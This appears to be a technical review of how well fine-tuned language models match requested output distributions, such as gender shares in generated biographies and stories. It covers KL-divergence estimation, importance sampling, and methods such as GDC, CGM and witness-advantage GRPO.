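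Sampling from the base model would reveal the omission in the biography example. No biography is more than 6.8 times as probable under the target as under the base model, so biographies that make up 20% of the target must make up at least 3% of the base model's output. A sample of 10,000 base-model biographies would contain at least about 300 of them. Each would have an extremely low π(x), so the estimated forward KL would be large. The two estimates of Z would also differ, with 1.85 from the base model and 1.48 from π.

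### How many samples an estimate needs

Samples from the base model q give a reliable estimate of the normalizing constant Z only if the target distribution p is not too far from q. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that importance sampling needs about exp(D(p‖q)) samples, provided that ln(p(x)/q(x)) stays close to its average for texts drawn from p. The estimate of Z is accurate with far more samples than this and likely to be much too low with far fewer.

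For a target of 50% female biographies, D(p‖a) is 0.65 nats and the threshold is about two texts. For a target in which every text contains a word that the base model uses in 8 of every 100,000 texts, the divergence is −ln(0.00008) ≈ 9.4 nats and the threshold is 12,500 texts.

These thresholds are orders of magnitude, not recommended sample sizes. Two biographies are not enough, and a sample of 12,500 texts has a 37% chance of not containing the rare word. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) points out that the relative error vanishes only if the expected number of relevant samples grows without limit. Estimating Z to within 1% at 95% confidence takes about 100,000 base-model texts for the biographies and 480 million for the rare word. For rare features, evaluators therefore sample from a fine-tuned model, even though it may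 miss part of the target.

That danger can also make the exponential rule fail. The model that neglects 20% of the target is 2.26 nats away from it, which suggests a threshold of ten samples, yet even 10,000 almost always fail. The rule fails because ln(p/π) is far from its average for a fifth of the target's texts. Beh and colleagues give an exact condition that covers such cases. The estimate is reliable when the number of samples, n, is much larger than p(x)/q(x) for nearly all texts x drawn from the target. This ratio is 200,000 for the neglected texts, so n has to be far larger than that.

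A related quantity, the average of p(x)/q(x) over the target, determines the variance of the estimate of Z. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that this average is always at least exp(D(p‖q)) and can exceed it by any amount, because the logarithm in the KL divergence reduces the influence of rare, large weights. For the model that neglects 20% of the target, the average is about 40,000, while exp(D(p‖q)) is 9.6.

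### Bounds from both sides

A single estimate of Z does not show whether it is too low. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a lower and an upper bound on ln Z.

The simplest version uses one text at a time. The average of ln(P(x)/π(x)) is ln Z − D(π‖p) over texts drawn from π and ln Z + D(p‖π) over texts drawn from the target p, so the two averages bound ln Z from below and above. Subtracting the first from the second gives the sum of the reverse and forward KL divergences, without requiring Z. In the biography example with 36.7% women, the averages are 0.580 and 0.653, and the true value of ln Z is 0.616.

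Zhao and colleagues tighten such bounds with *sequential Monte Carlo*, which builds K texts in parallel. After each token, the procedure weights every partial text, then copies promising ones and drops unpromising ones. The weights come from learned *twist functions*, which approximate V(h), the average tilt after an opening h. Multiplying the average weights from all steps gives an unbiased estimate of Z, even if the twist functions are poor. The logarithm of this estimate is on average too low, which gives the lower bound on ln Z. Repeating the procedure with an exact sample from the target among the K texts gives the upper bound. The KL divergences in both directions between the target and the output of the whole sampling procedure add up to at most the distance between the bounds. To assess π alone, one can insert both bounds into the formula for D(π‖p).

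Exact samples can reveal neglected texts that samples from π would miss. With the model that neglects 20% of the target, ten exact samples have an 89% chance of including a neglected text, and each such text has an enormous P(x)/π(x). Exact samples are difficult to obtain, however. For the balanced biographies, one can keep every female biography that the base model writes and each other biography with probability 0.08, which takes about seven base-model texts per exact sample. For the rare word, each exact sample requires 12,500 texts.

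### Measuring the distance from the base model

Many evaluations report D(π‖a), the distance of the fine-tuned model from the base model, because computing it requires neither Z nor the target. The standard estimate is the average of ln(π(x)/a(x)) over texts sampled from π. This estimate can be noisy, and even negative when the sample is small.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise with a classical technique, Rao–Blackwellisation. At each step of a generated text, the standard estimate uses the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the token sampled from π. The new estimator instead uses the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, then adds up the steps, and it remains unbiased.

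For example, suppose that one token decides whether a biography is about a woman, and that π, under which 36.7% of biographies are about women, differs from the base model only in that token. The standard estimator gives 1.60 nats for each biography of a woman and −0.38 for each other biography. With 10,000 texts, its standard error is 0.010. The new estimator gives the true value, 0.35 nats, for every text, so its standard error is zero.

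But a precise distance from the base model does not show how close π is to the target. The reverse KL divergence that CGM-reward minimises has two further terms:

D(π‖p) = D(π‖a) − λ·E_π[φ(x)] + ln Z.

The new estimator cannot estimate D(π‖p) directly because the target's next-token probabilities are unknown. Using it for the first term alone can increase the standard error. When π is close to p, the fluctuations of ln(π(x)/a(x)) and λ·φ(x) largely cancel, and replacing only one of them removes this cancellation. In the example, with Z known and 10,000 texts, the standard error of D(π‖p) would rise from 0.003 to 0.012 nats.

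A small change per token can add up to a larger change than the request requires. Smith and colleagues report that their fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-following model with nine billion parameters, stay within a symmetrised KL divergence (one that combines both directions) of 1.7 nats from the base model, or less than 0.01 nats per token. In stories about lawyers, the base model made 18% of the protagonists women, and the closest balanced distribution is only about 0.5 nats away, adding the two directions. The comparison is rough because 1.7 nats is an upper limit and other professions may start out more lopsided.

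### What a moment reveals about the distribution

The forward KL divergence splits exactly into a part for the feature and a part for the texts within each feature value. Write p(v) and π(v) for the probabilities that a text has the feature value v, and p(·|v) and π(·|v) for the distributions over texts with that value. Then

D(p‖π) = Σᵥ p(v) · ln( p(v)/π(v) ) + Σᵥ p(v) · D( p(·|v) ‖ π(·|v) ).

The feature part depends only on the shares that an evaluator can count. The within-value part measures how far the model has changed the mix of texts that share a feature value. Neither part can be negative. In a proof about rare events, Beh and colleagues use the special case in which the whole target lies within one event, as it does under a pointwise constraint. If 90% of a model's texts contain a required word, the feature part is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 nats, and any remaining divergence lies within the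 texts that contain the word.

The within-value part has a convenient property. Because the tilt depends only on the features, p(·|v) is the same as a(·|v). One can therefore sort a sample of base-model texts by feature value and compute, for each value,

D( a(·|v) ‖ π(·|v) ) = average of ln( a(x)/π(x) ) − ln( a(v)/π(v) ),

with no importance weights and no estimate of Z. A sample of 20,000 biographies supplies about 1,480 texts for the part about women. A model that has lost some of its female biographies gives them very low probabilities, which raises the average.

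If a model reaches 50% women with only half of the repertoire, as in the earlier example, the feature part is zero and all of the divergence is in the within-value part. In the scientist biographies, according to Eikema and colleagues, 1.8% of the base model's biographies were about scientists, including 0.14% about female scientists. If the target is only scientists, half of them women, the base model's feature part is 4.6 nats and its within-value part is zero. In the fine-tuned model, 19.6% of the biographies were about female scientists and 49.4% about other scientists, so the feature part was only 0.47 nats. But training can also change which biographies of scientists the model writes, and these shares don't measure that.

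### What a small divergence guarantees

A small KL divergence, for its part, does not ensure a small moment error. For a yes/no feature, the moment error is at most the total variation distance, since the texts with the feature are one particular set of outputs. *Pinsker's inequality* then gives

moment error ≤ TVD(p, π) ≤ √( D(p‖π)/2 ).

To guarantee an error of at most one percentage point, the KL divergence must be no more than 2 · 0.01² = 0.0002 nats for the whole text. This limit can't be much looser, because a model that writes 49% female biographies and is otherwise perfect is almost exactly 0.0002 nats from the balanced target. For larger divergences, the decomposition gives the lowest share of female biographies that a model can produce at each divergence.

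| Forward KL from the balanced target, nats per text | Lowest possible share of women |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 49% |
| 0.01 | 43% |
| 0.037 | 36.7% |
| 0.1 | 29% |
| 0.65 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 3.5% |

A model with a divergence of 0.65 nats could be the unaltered base model, and one with a divergence of 1 nat could be more biased than the base model. Yet over a text of 40 tokens, 1 nat is only 0.025 nats per token, which would count as a close match in most comparisons of language models. Counting outputs is therefore the better way to test whether a model produces the requested share, while the divergences are needed to measure everything else.

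### Choosing and reporting the measures

| Measure | What it requires | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment error | Texts from π | A wrong share or average | Any change among texts with equal features |
| D(π‖a) | Texts from π, with probabilities under π and a | How far training has moved the model | Whether the request required the movement |
| Reverse KL, D(π‖p) | Texts from π and an independent estimate of Z | Texts that π produces too often | The severity of omissions: losing 20% of the target costs only 0.22 nats |
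| Forward KL, D(p‖π) | Weighted texts from a sampler that covers the target, or exact samples | Target texts that π neglects | Neglected texts, if π itself is the sampler |
| Total variation distance | The same as forward KL | The largest error in the probability of any set of texts | Which texts are affected, and omissions if π is the sampler |
| Effective sample size, largest weight | The importance weights | Estimates that depend on a few texts | Regions that the sampler never visits |
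| Two-sided bounds on ln Z | Exact samples from the target | Errors in Z and omissions by the sampler | Little in principle, but exact samples may be too costly |

None of these measures can detect errors in the classifier that computes the feature.

An evaluation should state the specified moment, the fitted target's moment and the trained model's moment, along with the number of texts, the decoding method and the number of training runs. For a divergence, it should give the direction, the reference distribution (base model or target) and the value both per text and per token. If the divergence depends on Z, readers also need to know which model generated the samples and how many there were. Where the base model covers the target, the most informative check is to estimate Z once from base-model texts and once from fine-tuned texts and publish both values with their standard errors, which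 takes little effort.

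## How close did the first fine-tuned models come?

### Thirteen requests for biographies

Khalifa and colleagues tested distributional constraints in six experiments on biographies, all with the fine-tuned GPT-2 small as the base model. In the first, half the biographies had to be about women. In the second, four groups of professions each had a target share. In each of the other four, every biography had to be about someone in a given profession (a pointwise constraint), and half had to be about women (a distributional constraint).

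The profession features are defined by word lists. A biography counts as scientific if it contains any of ten words, including "chemist", "philosopher" and "student". Business and politics share a list with words such as "lawyer", "journalist" and "queen". One sample from the business experiment introduces an "american actress, singer, and beauty pageant contestant" and continues, "he is also a journalist". This text counts as business and politics because of "journalist" and also as art because of "actress" and "singer", but the pronoun rule does not count it as about a woman. The shares below therefore measure which words appear in the texts, and only roughly what the texts are about.

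Each update used a batch of 2,048 texts, and the longest training took about 72 hours on two graphics processors. The paper's appendix lists 3,000 training updates, while its main text mentions 30,000 steps for the pointwise experiments. The results table has one number for each constraint, with no margin of error.

| Experiment | Feature | Requested | Before | After | Missed by (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
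| 1 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% | 13.3 |
| 2 | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% | 8.4 |
| 2 | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% | 19.9 |
| 2 | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% | 0.2 |
| 2 | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% | 1.9 |
| 3 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% | 18.1 |
| 3 | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% | 7.1 |
| 4 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% | 13.4 |
| 4 | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% | 11.4 |
| 5 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% | 12.3 |
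| 5 | Business and politics | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% | 17.6 |
| 6 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% | 21.2 |
| 6 | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% | 25.3 |

Khalifa and colleagues report 35.6% women for the first experiment in their text but 36.7% in their table. During training, they evaluated the model on 2,048 texts at a time, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the two figures could come from two evaluations of the same model. But sampling error of this size cannot explain a 13-point miss. All thirteen shares moved in the requested direction, and the average miss was also 13 points.

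### Rare features and reductions

Features that were rare in the base model fell furthest short of their targets. In the four experiments with a pointwise constraint, the miss grew as the starting share shrank, from 7 percentage points for sports to 25 for science. When the model had to meet four profession targets at once, science missed by 20 points and art by 8. Rarity is not the only factor, because art and business started from similar shares in their own experiments (11.4% and 10.1%) but had misses that differed by 6 points.

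The model met the requested reductions more closely than the increases. But business and politics each began within a point of their targets, so sports was the only real test of a reduction. Sports had to fall by 9.5 points, whereas art had to rise by 29 and science by 38.5.

The target distribution multiplies odds, so percentage points may be the wrong scale for comparing these requests. The next table compares each requested multiplier with the one the trained model achieved.

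| Feature | Multiplier requested | Multiplier achieved | Portion achieved, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (experiment 1) | 12.5 | 7.3 | 78% |
| Art (experiment 2) | 5.5 | 3.8 | 78% |
| Science (experiment 2) | 44 | 17 | 74% |
| Sports (experiment 2) | 0.46 | 0.56 | 75% |

The model made about three quarters of the requested change in all four cases, whether the feature was common or rare and whether its share had to rise or fall. Science fell further short of its target than art mainly because the requested change was much larger, and sports came close to its target because the requested change was small. Four figures from two experiments are not enough to establish a rule, and results varied more in the experiments with a pointwise constraint, where the share of women moved by between 64% (with science) and 80% (with business) of the requested change.

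The second experiment was also harder than it looks. Its four targets add up to 100%, so biographies had to belong to an average of one profession group each. That average was 0.43 in the base model and 0.74 after training. If no biography belonged to two groups, every biography would have to belong to exactly one, which would amount to a pointwise constraint that more than half of the base model's output would violate. Overlaps such as the actress and journalist relax the requirement somewhat.

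### How much of the miss comes from the fitted target?

Part of each miss may have arisen before training began, because Khalifa and colleagues accepted an error of up to ten points in the fitted target for a single feature. If their search started at λ = 0 and stopped once it came within this tolerance, the fitted target in the first experiment would have had only about 40% women. The trained model would then have missed the fitted target by about three points, and the other ten points would have come from stopping the search early. The results table omits the moments of the fitted targets, which are needed to check this.

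The tolerance doesn't explain the largest misses, since it allows at most ten points per feature. Science was off target by 20 points in the second experiment and by 25 in the sixth. In the sixth experiment, a sample of 20,000 texts for fitting λ would also contain only about 28 biographies of female scientists, given the 0.14% share that Eikema and colleagues measured. With so few, chance alone would typically put the fitted share of women off by about five points.

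### "Moderate residual gap"

In their discussion section, Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models still produce texts that violate the constraints, and they call what remains a "moderate residual gap". They are more positive elsewhere, writing that the experiments with a pointwise constraint increased both features "with just the right amount to reach the desired expectations". In their conference slides, they describe GDC as "working well in both directions" on the four professions.

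In the experiments these phrases describe, between 7% and 25% of the biographies were about people in the wrong profession, and the share of women was 12 to 21 percentage points lower than requested. In the second experiment, the fine-tuned model produced half as many scientific biographies as requested, though 13 times as many as the base model.

### Seventeen pointwise constraints

The biography experiments could not be compared with the reward methods of the time, which had no way to express a target of 50%. Comparison was possible for pointwise constraints, which Khalifa and colleagues tested in 17 experiments on the original GPT-2 small. Nine required a particular word, four required a word from a topical list, and four required a classifier to judge the text positive, very positive, very negative or clickbait.

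"A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation" compares GDC with three forms of reinforcement learning. The first, REINFORCE, maximises the share of texts that satisfy the constraint and ignores the base model. The second uses the same algorithm with the target score P(x) as the reward. The third, from Ziegler and colleagues (2019), combines a reward for satisfying the constraint with a KL penalty. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

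REINFORCE reached the highest constraint satisfaction early in training, but it moved very far from GPT-2 and wrote texts such as "High quality performance high quality performance product". With P(x) as the reward, the model concentrated on a few fluent sentences. PPO with a KL penalty satisfied the constraints slightly more often than GDC, but its training was unstable and its output was less varied. In the "very positive" experiment, two sentences made up almost 8,000 of PPO's 10,000 samples. A similar loss of variety occurred in 5 of the 17 experiments.

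GDC stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best diversity scores overall. Khalifa and colleagues measured repetition within and between texts. They also compared word frequencies in 68,000 texts from each method, using only texts that satisfied the constraint, and GDC had the richest vocabulary. But its average constraint satisfaction was below 100% and still rising when training stopped.

GDC also came closest to the target distribution in forward KL, the "most telling evaluation metric" according to the slides. But GDC was the only one of the four methods trained on forward KL, so the diversity scores, which no method optimised directly, are better evidence. The comparison with PPO also depends on PPO's settings, which included a KL target of 6 nats. This kind of PPO strengthens its KL penalty when the model moves further than the target from GPT-2. For seven of the nine single words, a model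 would have to be more than 6 nats from GPT-2 to use the word in every text, so the penalty worked against doing so.

A separate test compared GDC with two other ways of controlling sentiment. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model) adjusts GPT-2's internal activations as it generates text. CTRL, a model about 14 times as large as GPT-2 small, responds to codes such as a review rating. Each method generated 100 continuations for each of five short openings, such as "The chicken". Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, here a GPT-2 small. Lower values usually indicate more fluent text.

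| Method | Positive when requested | Negative when requested | Perplexity (positive, negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 52% | 14% | 29.3, 27.7 |
| CTRL, same sampling settings | 28% | 16% | 76.5, 82.1 |
| CTRL, its recommended settings | 78% | 44% | 26.8, 28.5 |
| GDC | 56% | 51% | 13.5, 13.6 |

With 500 texts per figure, GDC's lead over PPLM is within sampling error on positive sentiment but clear on negative sentiment. With CTRL's recommended settings, CTRL did much better than GDC on positive sentiment. GDC's low perplexity partly reflects the model chosen to measure it, because GDC started from GPT-2 small. The constraint required every continuation to have the specified sentiment, but barely half of GDC's did, on openings it had not trained on.

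Training was also slower for rarer words. Khalifa and colleagues trained models to include "US", "Paris" or "Vampire", which appear in roughly one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 GPT-2 texts. They trained for 10,000 updates, using three random seeds for each word. Updating the proposal during training made learning much faster than sampling from the base model throughout, and the advantage was larger for rarer words.

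### Reducing the noise in training

Korbak and colleagues tested whether adding a baseline to GDC would bring the models closer to their targets. They compared the improved method, GDC++, with GDC on ten tasks, again using GPT-2 small. Six tasks were pointwise, and the other four used the biography model. One of those four requested 50% women, and another requested 25% each of science, art, sports and business. The last two requested only sports biographies and only politics biographies, respectively, with half about women in each case.

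The baseline brought the trained models closer to both the target distribution and the base model, and made training smoother. Korbak and colleagues described the gain in constraint satisfaction as slight. They also repeated the task with four shares of 25% at batch sizes from 256 to 2,048 texts. GDC++ came closer to the requested shares and had a lower forward KL at every size, with the clearest advantage in small batches. Khalifa and colleagues had used batches of 2,048 in their biography experiments, so a baseline would probably have improved their results only modestly.

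The benefit is clearest in the task of including the word "amazing" in every text. With batches of 256, GDC++ included it in 50% of texts, half the target rate, after sampling a million texts, while GDC never reached 50%. With batches of 2,048, GDC++ needed four million texts to reach the same rate. The smaller batches therefore required a quarter as many texts, but about 3,900 updates instead of 2,000.

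To confirm the cause, Korbak and colleagues measured the variance of the gradient estimates in one pointwise and one distributional task, with three random seeds each. The variance was lower with the baseline in both tasks. GDC and GDC++ train the same network towards the same target with the same loss, so the improvement from GDC++ means that noise in the updates caused some of the original gap.

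### Changing the divergence

Go and colleagues changed the loss, comparing forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their thirteen tasks included reducing gender and religious bias, requiring particular words, keeping summaries factually consistent and writing code that compiles. They evaluated each trained model with all four divergences, so that no loss was judged only by the divergence it minimized.

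No divergence was best on every task. Jensen–Shannon frequently outperformed forward KL, the loss used in GDC, by a wide margin. Surprisingly, on many targets it did so even when success was measured by forward KL, the quantity GDC is trained to minimize. Go and colleagues point out that some losses may make it easier for gradient descent to find a good solution.

Jensen–Shannon training sometimes reached a lower forward KL than forward-KL training did with the same network. In those cases, the network was evidently capable of a closer match, so at least part of the gap left by forward-KL training came from the training and not from the limits of the network. However, a lower divergence does not guarantee that the share of women is closer to the target.

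The differences between the losses persisted as Go and colleagues increased the model size from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and they expect the same for larger models. But even if one loss comes closest at every size, models trained with it can still fall short of the requested shares.

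## How close do larger, instruction-tuned models come, and does the match hold for new prompts?

The biography models wrote without a prompt, so a single share described everything they produced. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, write in response to prompts. Their share can be right on average but wrong for every prompt. If a model makes all its nurses women and all its pilots men, half of its characters may be women although neither profession is balanced. The model therefore has to match the requested share for each prompt, but fine-tuning can cover only some of the prompts that users will write.

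Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested models on prompts from the training set and on new ones. Only one experiment, on children's stories, had models write longer free text. In most of the others, models chose from a list, such as the sides of a coin or the options in a survey question, and in one they gave answers of a word or two.

### Balanced stories about eight professions

Smith and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B-IT to write stories with as many female as male protagonists. Each prompt asked for a short story in words a three-year-old would understand and supplied the opening, such as "Once upon a time there was a lawyer named". Training covered eight professions, including doctor, lawyer, teacher and pilot.

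The feature is 1 if the character with the profession is female, −1 if the character is male and 0 if a simple program cannot tell. The program first checks whether the second sentence begins with a pronoun such as "he" or "she", then looks for a title or a known first name in the first sentence. The target moment is zero for each profession. A model could also reach zero by never revealing a character's gender, but that would not lower the reported imbalance, which is the difference between the numbers of male and female characters divided by their sum. An imbalance of 0 means parity, and 1 means that all the characters have the same gender. Before fine-tuning, 18% of the lawyers were women, an imbalance of about 0.64.

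Using 2,048 stories per profession, Smith and colleagues compared the same prompt with and without an instruction to use male and female characters with roughly equal probabilities. The instruction reduced the gender imbalance but did not eliminate it. They kept the instruction in the prompt during fine-tuning, so training only had to correct the remaining imbalance.

One model learned all eight professions by minimizing the sum of their losses. Each of the 200 updates used 64 stories per profession, or about 100,000 stories in all. Training took six hours on one graphics processor and adjusted only 110 million added parameters, leaving the original nine billion unchanged.

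CGM-relax, which penalises moment error directly, reduced imbalance more than threefold relative to GDC. All methods used the same batch size, and those that need tilt weights used the same estimates. However, GDC was at a disadvantage because its loss, as written in the paper's appendix, has no baseline, while both CGM methods use one. In experiments by Korbak and colleagues, this correction brought GPT-2 models closer to their targets.

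A ratio between two methods does not show how balanced the stories became, and the paper plots the remaining imbalance without giving numbers. The loss gives a rough idea of how much to expect. Smith and colleagues printed sample stories from a model with a penalty weight of ρ = 0.1. With this weight, the relax loss for lawyers is lowest at an imbalance of about 0.04, or 48% women, assuming that every character's gender is clear. Any imbalance beyond that would come from the training or from the limits of the network. Sampling noise is a smaller concern, since a perfectly balanced model would show an average imbalance of about 0.02 with 2,048 stories per profession.

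The reported divergence from the base model, at most 1.7 nats per story, may understate how much fine-tuning changed the model to achieve this gain. Smith and colleagues estimated the divergence in both directions from stories that the fine-tuned model wrote, so the estimate would miss any stories that the base model writes but the fine-tuned model no longer does.

The request was also easier than those in the biography experiments. Going from 18% to 50% multiplies the odds by 4.6, compared with 12.5 for biographies of women and 44 for scientists. The supplied opening also ends in "named", so the model starts by writing the character's name, which usually determines the character's gender. Although the stories are free text, the model only has to learn a new distribution of first names for each profession, which is close to choosing among a few answers, and it can write the rest of the story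 as before.

An earlier version of the paper reported a similar test on TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained only on synthetic children's stories. Before fine-tuning, 16% of the lawyers in its output were women. CGM-relax reduced the imbalance over five times more than GDC did, but it also moved further from the base model. CGM-reward reduced the imbalance slightly more than GDC and stayed slightly closer to the base model. Since GDC and CGM-reward train towards the same fitted target and differ mainly in the direction of the KL divergence, most of the gain from CGM-relax must have come from penalising the moment error itself.

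### Professions outside the training set

Smith and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned Gemma model on six professions not seen in training. Its outputs became more balanced for four of them and less balanced for two. These prompts were easy to generalise to because they differed from the training prompts by one word.

Six professions are too few to show a general tendency towards balance. If training had changed the balance for each new profession at random, with improvement and worsening equally likely, there would have been a 34% chance that at least four of the six improved. In the earlier experiment with TinyStories-33M, the held-out professions were sheriff, judge, accountant, dancer, athlete and baker. Training significantly reduced the imbalance for some of them but did not bring the group to parity.

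Results may be mixed because the training prompts do not determine what the model should learn. It could learn to balance the genders whatever the profession, to make women more likely in professions like law and less likely in professions like nursing, or to apply a separate correction for each of the eight words. All of these produce parity on the training prompts, but a general shift towards women, for example, would make a new profession worse if most of its characters were already women. A user who needs parity for a particular profession should therefore include it in the training or at least measure the gender balance for it afterwards.

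### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

One remedy for new requests might be to train the model to follow whatever distribution the prompt specifies. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this in *Sample What You Say* with distributions over finite sets of outcomes. In one prompt, the model has to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads once and report the result. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

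Yet the model could describe such distributions. When Arabi and colleagues prompted it to name a distribution and give its parameters, its output was correct for at least 90% of the targets in five of six families. This is a weak test of knowledge because the prompt can contain the answer. In the geometric case, the prompt describes repeated trials that each succeed with probability 0.551, so the model only has to identify the family and copy the number. When prompted for five outcomes and their probabilities on other families, the model produced lists about as far from the target as its draws were, with a median total variation distance of 0.71 for the lists.

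The errors were in the model's probabilities before any sampling. For 27 targets with at most 12 outcomes, Arabi and colleagues computed the model's distribution exactly and found a median total variation distance of 0.37. Without training, larger models did no better. On families of distributions that the later training did not cover, four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters had median errors between 0.63 and 0.72, compared with 0.59 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

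These last figures are *excess* total variation distances. Even a perfect sampler rarely reproduces a distribution exactly in 500 draws, so Arabi and colleagues subtract a perfect sampler's average distance. An excess of zero means that the model matches the distribution as closely as a perfect sampler does on average.

### Why a score for the whole group teaches nothing

A natural way to teach a model to sample is to have it answer the same prompt many times and reward it when the answers, taken together, match the target. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, already generates a group of answers to each prompt. It gives each answer a reward, subtracts the group's average reward, and makes the answer more probable if the result is positive or less probable if it is negative.

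This subtraction cancels any reward that the whole group shares. Suppose 64 coin flips match the target badly and each receives a reward of −0.6. The average is also −0.6, so every answer ends up with zero. Answers in a group that matches the target perfectly also end up with zero, so the model learns nothing in either case.

Arabi and colleagues tried dividing 256 answers to one prompt into four groups of 64 and comparing the groups' scores. This makes the training signal no longer zero, but it rewards the wrong distribution, because small groups seldom match the target even when the model is perfect. For the coin that should land on heads 0.5% of the time, the average distance over groups of 64 flips is 0.0073 for a perfect model and 0.0050 for a model that never produces heads. Training on this score would therefore push the model to stop producing heads. In the experiment, the median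 distance on most training targets started and ended at 0.55.

The solution is to reward each answer according to how far the model over- or underproduces it. For an answer x with target probability p(x), the reward is

A(x) = 2 · ( p(x) − f(x) ),

where f(x) is the share of the *other* answers in the group that equal x. Suppose 43 of the 64 flips are heads. For each of these, 42 of the other 63 flips are also heads, so its reward is 2 · (0.005 − 0.667) = −1.32. Each flip of tails gets 2 · (0.995 − 0.317) = 1.36. After GRPO subtracts the group's average, −0.88 remains for heads and 1.80 for tails, and the update makes tails more probable.

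Arabi and colleagues call this reward the *witness advantage*, after the *witness function* of the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions. The witness function shows where two distributions differ. Here it is proportional to π(x) − p(x), and the squared discrepancy is the sum of (π(x) − p(x))² over all outcomes. They prove that, before GRPO subtracts the average, the expected update follows the negative gradient of this sum exactly. The subtraction adds a slight pressure towards fewer outcomes. For groups of 64 and a model that can represent any distribution, the subtraction shifts the optimum by at most 0.016 in total variation distance.

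The moment term of CGM-relax leads to the same reward if each possible outcome has its own yes/no feature. The squared moment error is then the sum of (π(x) − p(x))², and its gradient acts like a reward of 2 · (p(x) − π(x)). Leaving an answer out of its own count serves the same purpose as the correction for batch noise in CGM-relax, since both prevent the loss from favouring lopsided models. The GRPO runs also include a KL penalty towards the original model, with a weight of 0.02. In practice, the witness advantage, as used here, requires the target probability of every outcome, whereas CGM-relax can constrain a character's gender without a probability for each story. Arabi and colleagues name free-form text as a next step for their method.

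The size of the reward matters for rare outcomes. A version that used only the sign of A(x) worked about as well as the full reward on most families but failed on Zipf distributions, in which a few outcomes are common and many are rare. The median distance on the Zipf training targets ended at 0.60 with the sign alone and 0.10 with the full reward. In a group of 64 answers, an outcome with a target probability of 0.001 usually appears among the other answers either too often or not at all. The sign then depends only on whether the outcome appeared, and training raises its probability to about 0.011, roughly ten times the target.

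### New parameters and new families

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 targets from five families, including biased coins and Poisson distributions. They tested it on new parameters within those families and on 100 targets from five other families. As a comparison, they used supervised cross-entropy training on the stated probabilities. The distances in the table are median excess total variation distances, and the first two rows leave out the Zipf targets. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

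| | Untrained | Cross-entropy | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Distance, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| Distance, new families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU score | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval score | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

The witness advantage removed 79% of the error on the training targets, 67% on new parameters and 36% on new families. Cross-entropy training matched the known families more closely but damaged the model's other abilities. That damage may have been avoidable, because Arabi and colleagues did not tune the cross-entropy training to preserve general abilities. They used no KL penalty and set the learning rate five times higher than in the GRPO runs.

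The overall medians also combine families with very different results. Among the new families, the median distance fell from 0.606 to 0.139 for logarithmic series but rose slightly, from 0.615 to 0.623, for the number of boxes left empty when balls are thrown into them at random. For the coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, training lowered the probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041. The total variation distance is then only 0.036, but heads is still about eight times as likely as it should be.

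A model can reach a lower distance on new families without learning to use the prompt. Arabi and colleagues trained one model on a single geometric distribution with p = 0.551, and its median distance on the new families fell to 0.397. A model trained on five families, with the same prompt format and compute, reached only 0.447. But the first model had mostly learned one falling curve. Its largest gain was on logarithmic series, which have a similar shape, and it got worse on two of the five new families. On a geometric distribution with p = 0.155, its excess distance was 0.44 because it did not use the parameter in the prompt. The model trained on five families generalised more broadly despite its higher median, improving on all five new families.

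The prompts for new families listed the valid outcomes. Without the list, 77% of the median improvement remained, which suggests that copying from it explains only a small part of the gain. But the list was important for one family, the hypergeometric distribution, which gives, for example, the number of red balls in a handful drawn from a bag. With prompts in the original training format, which does not list the outcomes for this family, training barely changed the distance (0.625 before, 0.614 after), and the share of valid answers dropped from 64% to 40%.

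### Survey answers with the percentages in the prompt

Matching the distribution of answers in opinion surveys has a practical use, because social scientists have begun to use language models as stand-ins for respondents. In a second experiment, Arabi and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on two tasks at once: drawing coloured balls from an urn and answering questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of opinion questions with the distribution of answers in each country. The prompts listed at most six options with their probabilities and asked for one draw.

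Arabi and colleagues tested the model on opinion questions that were not used in training and on a new task, choosing books according to the stated preferences of demographic groups. In a further test, they removed the probabilities from the urn and opinion prompts, so the model had to infer them from the balls in the urn or from the respondent's country. The table again shows median excess total variation distances.

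| Test | Untrained Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Untrained Llama, 8 billion parameters | Trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions, new | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Urns, held out | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Book preferences, new task | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Urns and opinions, no stated probabilities | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

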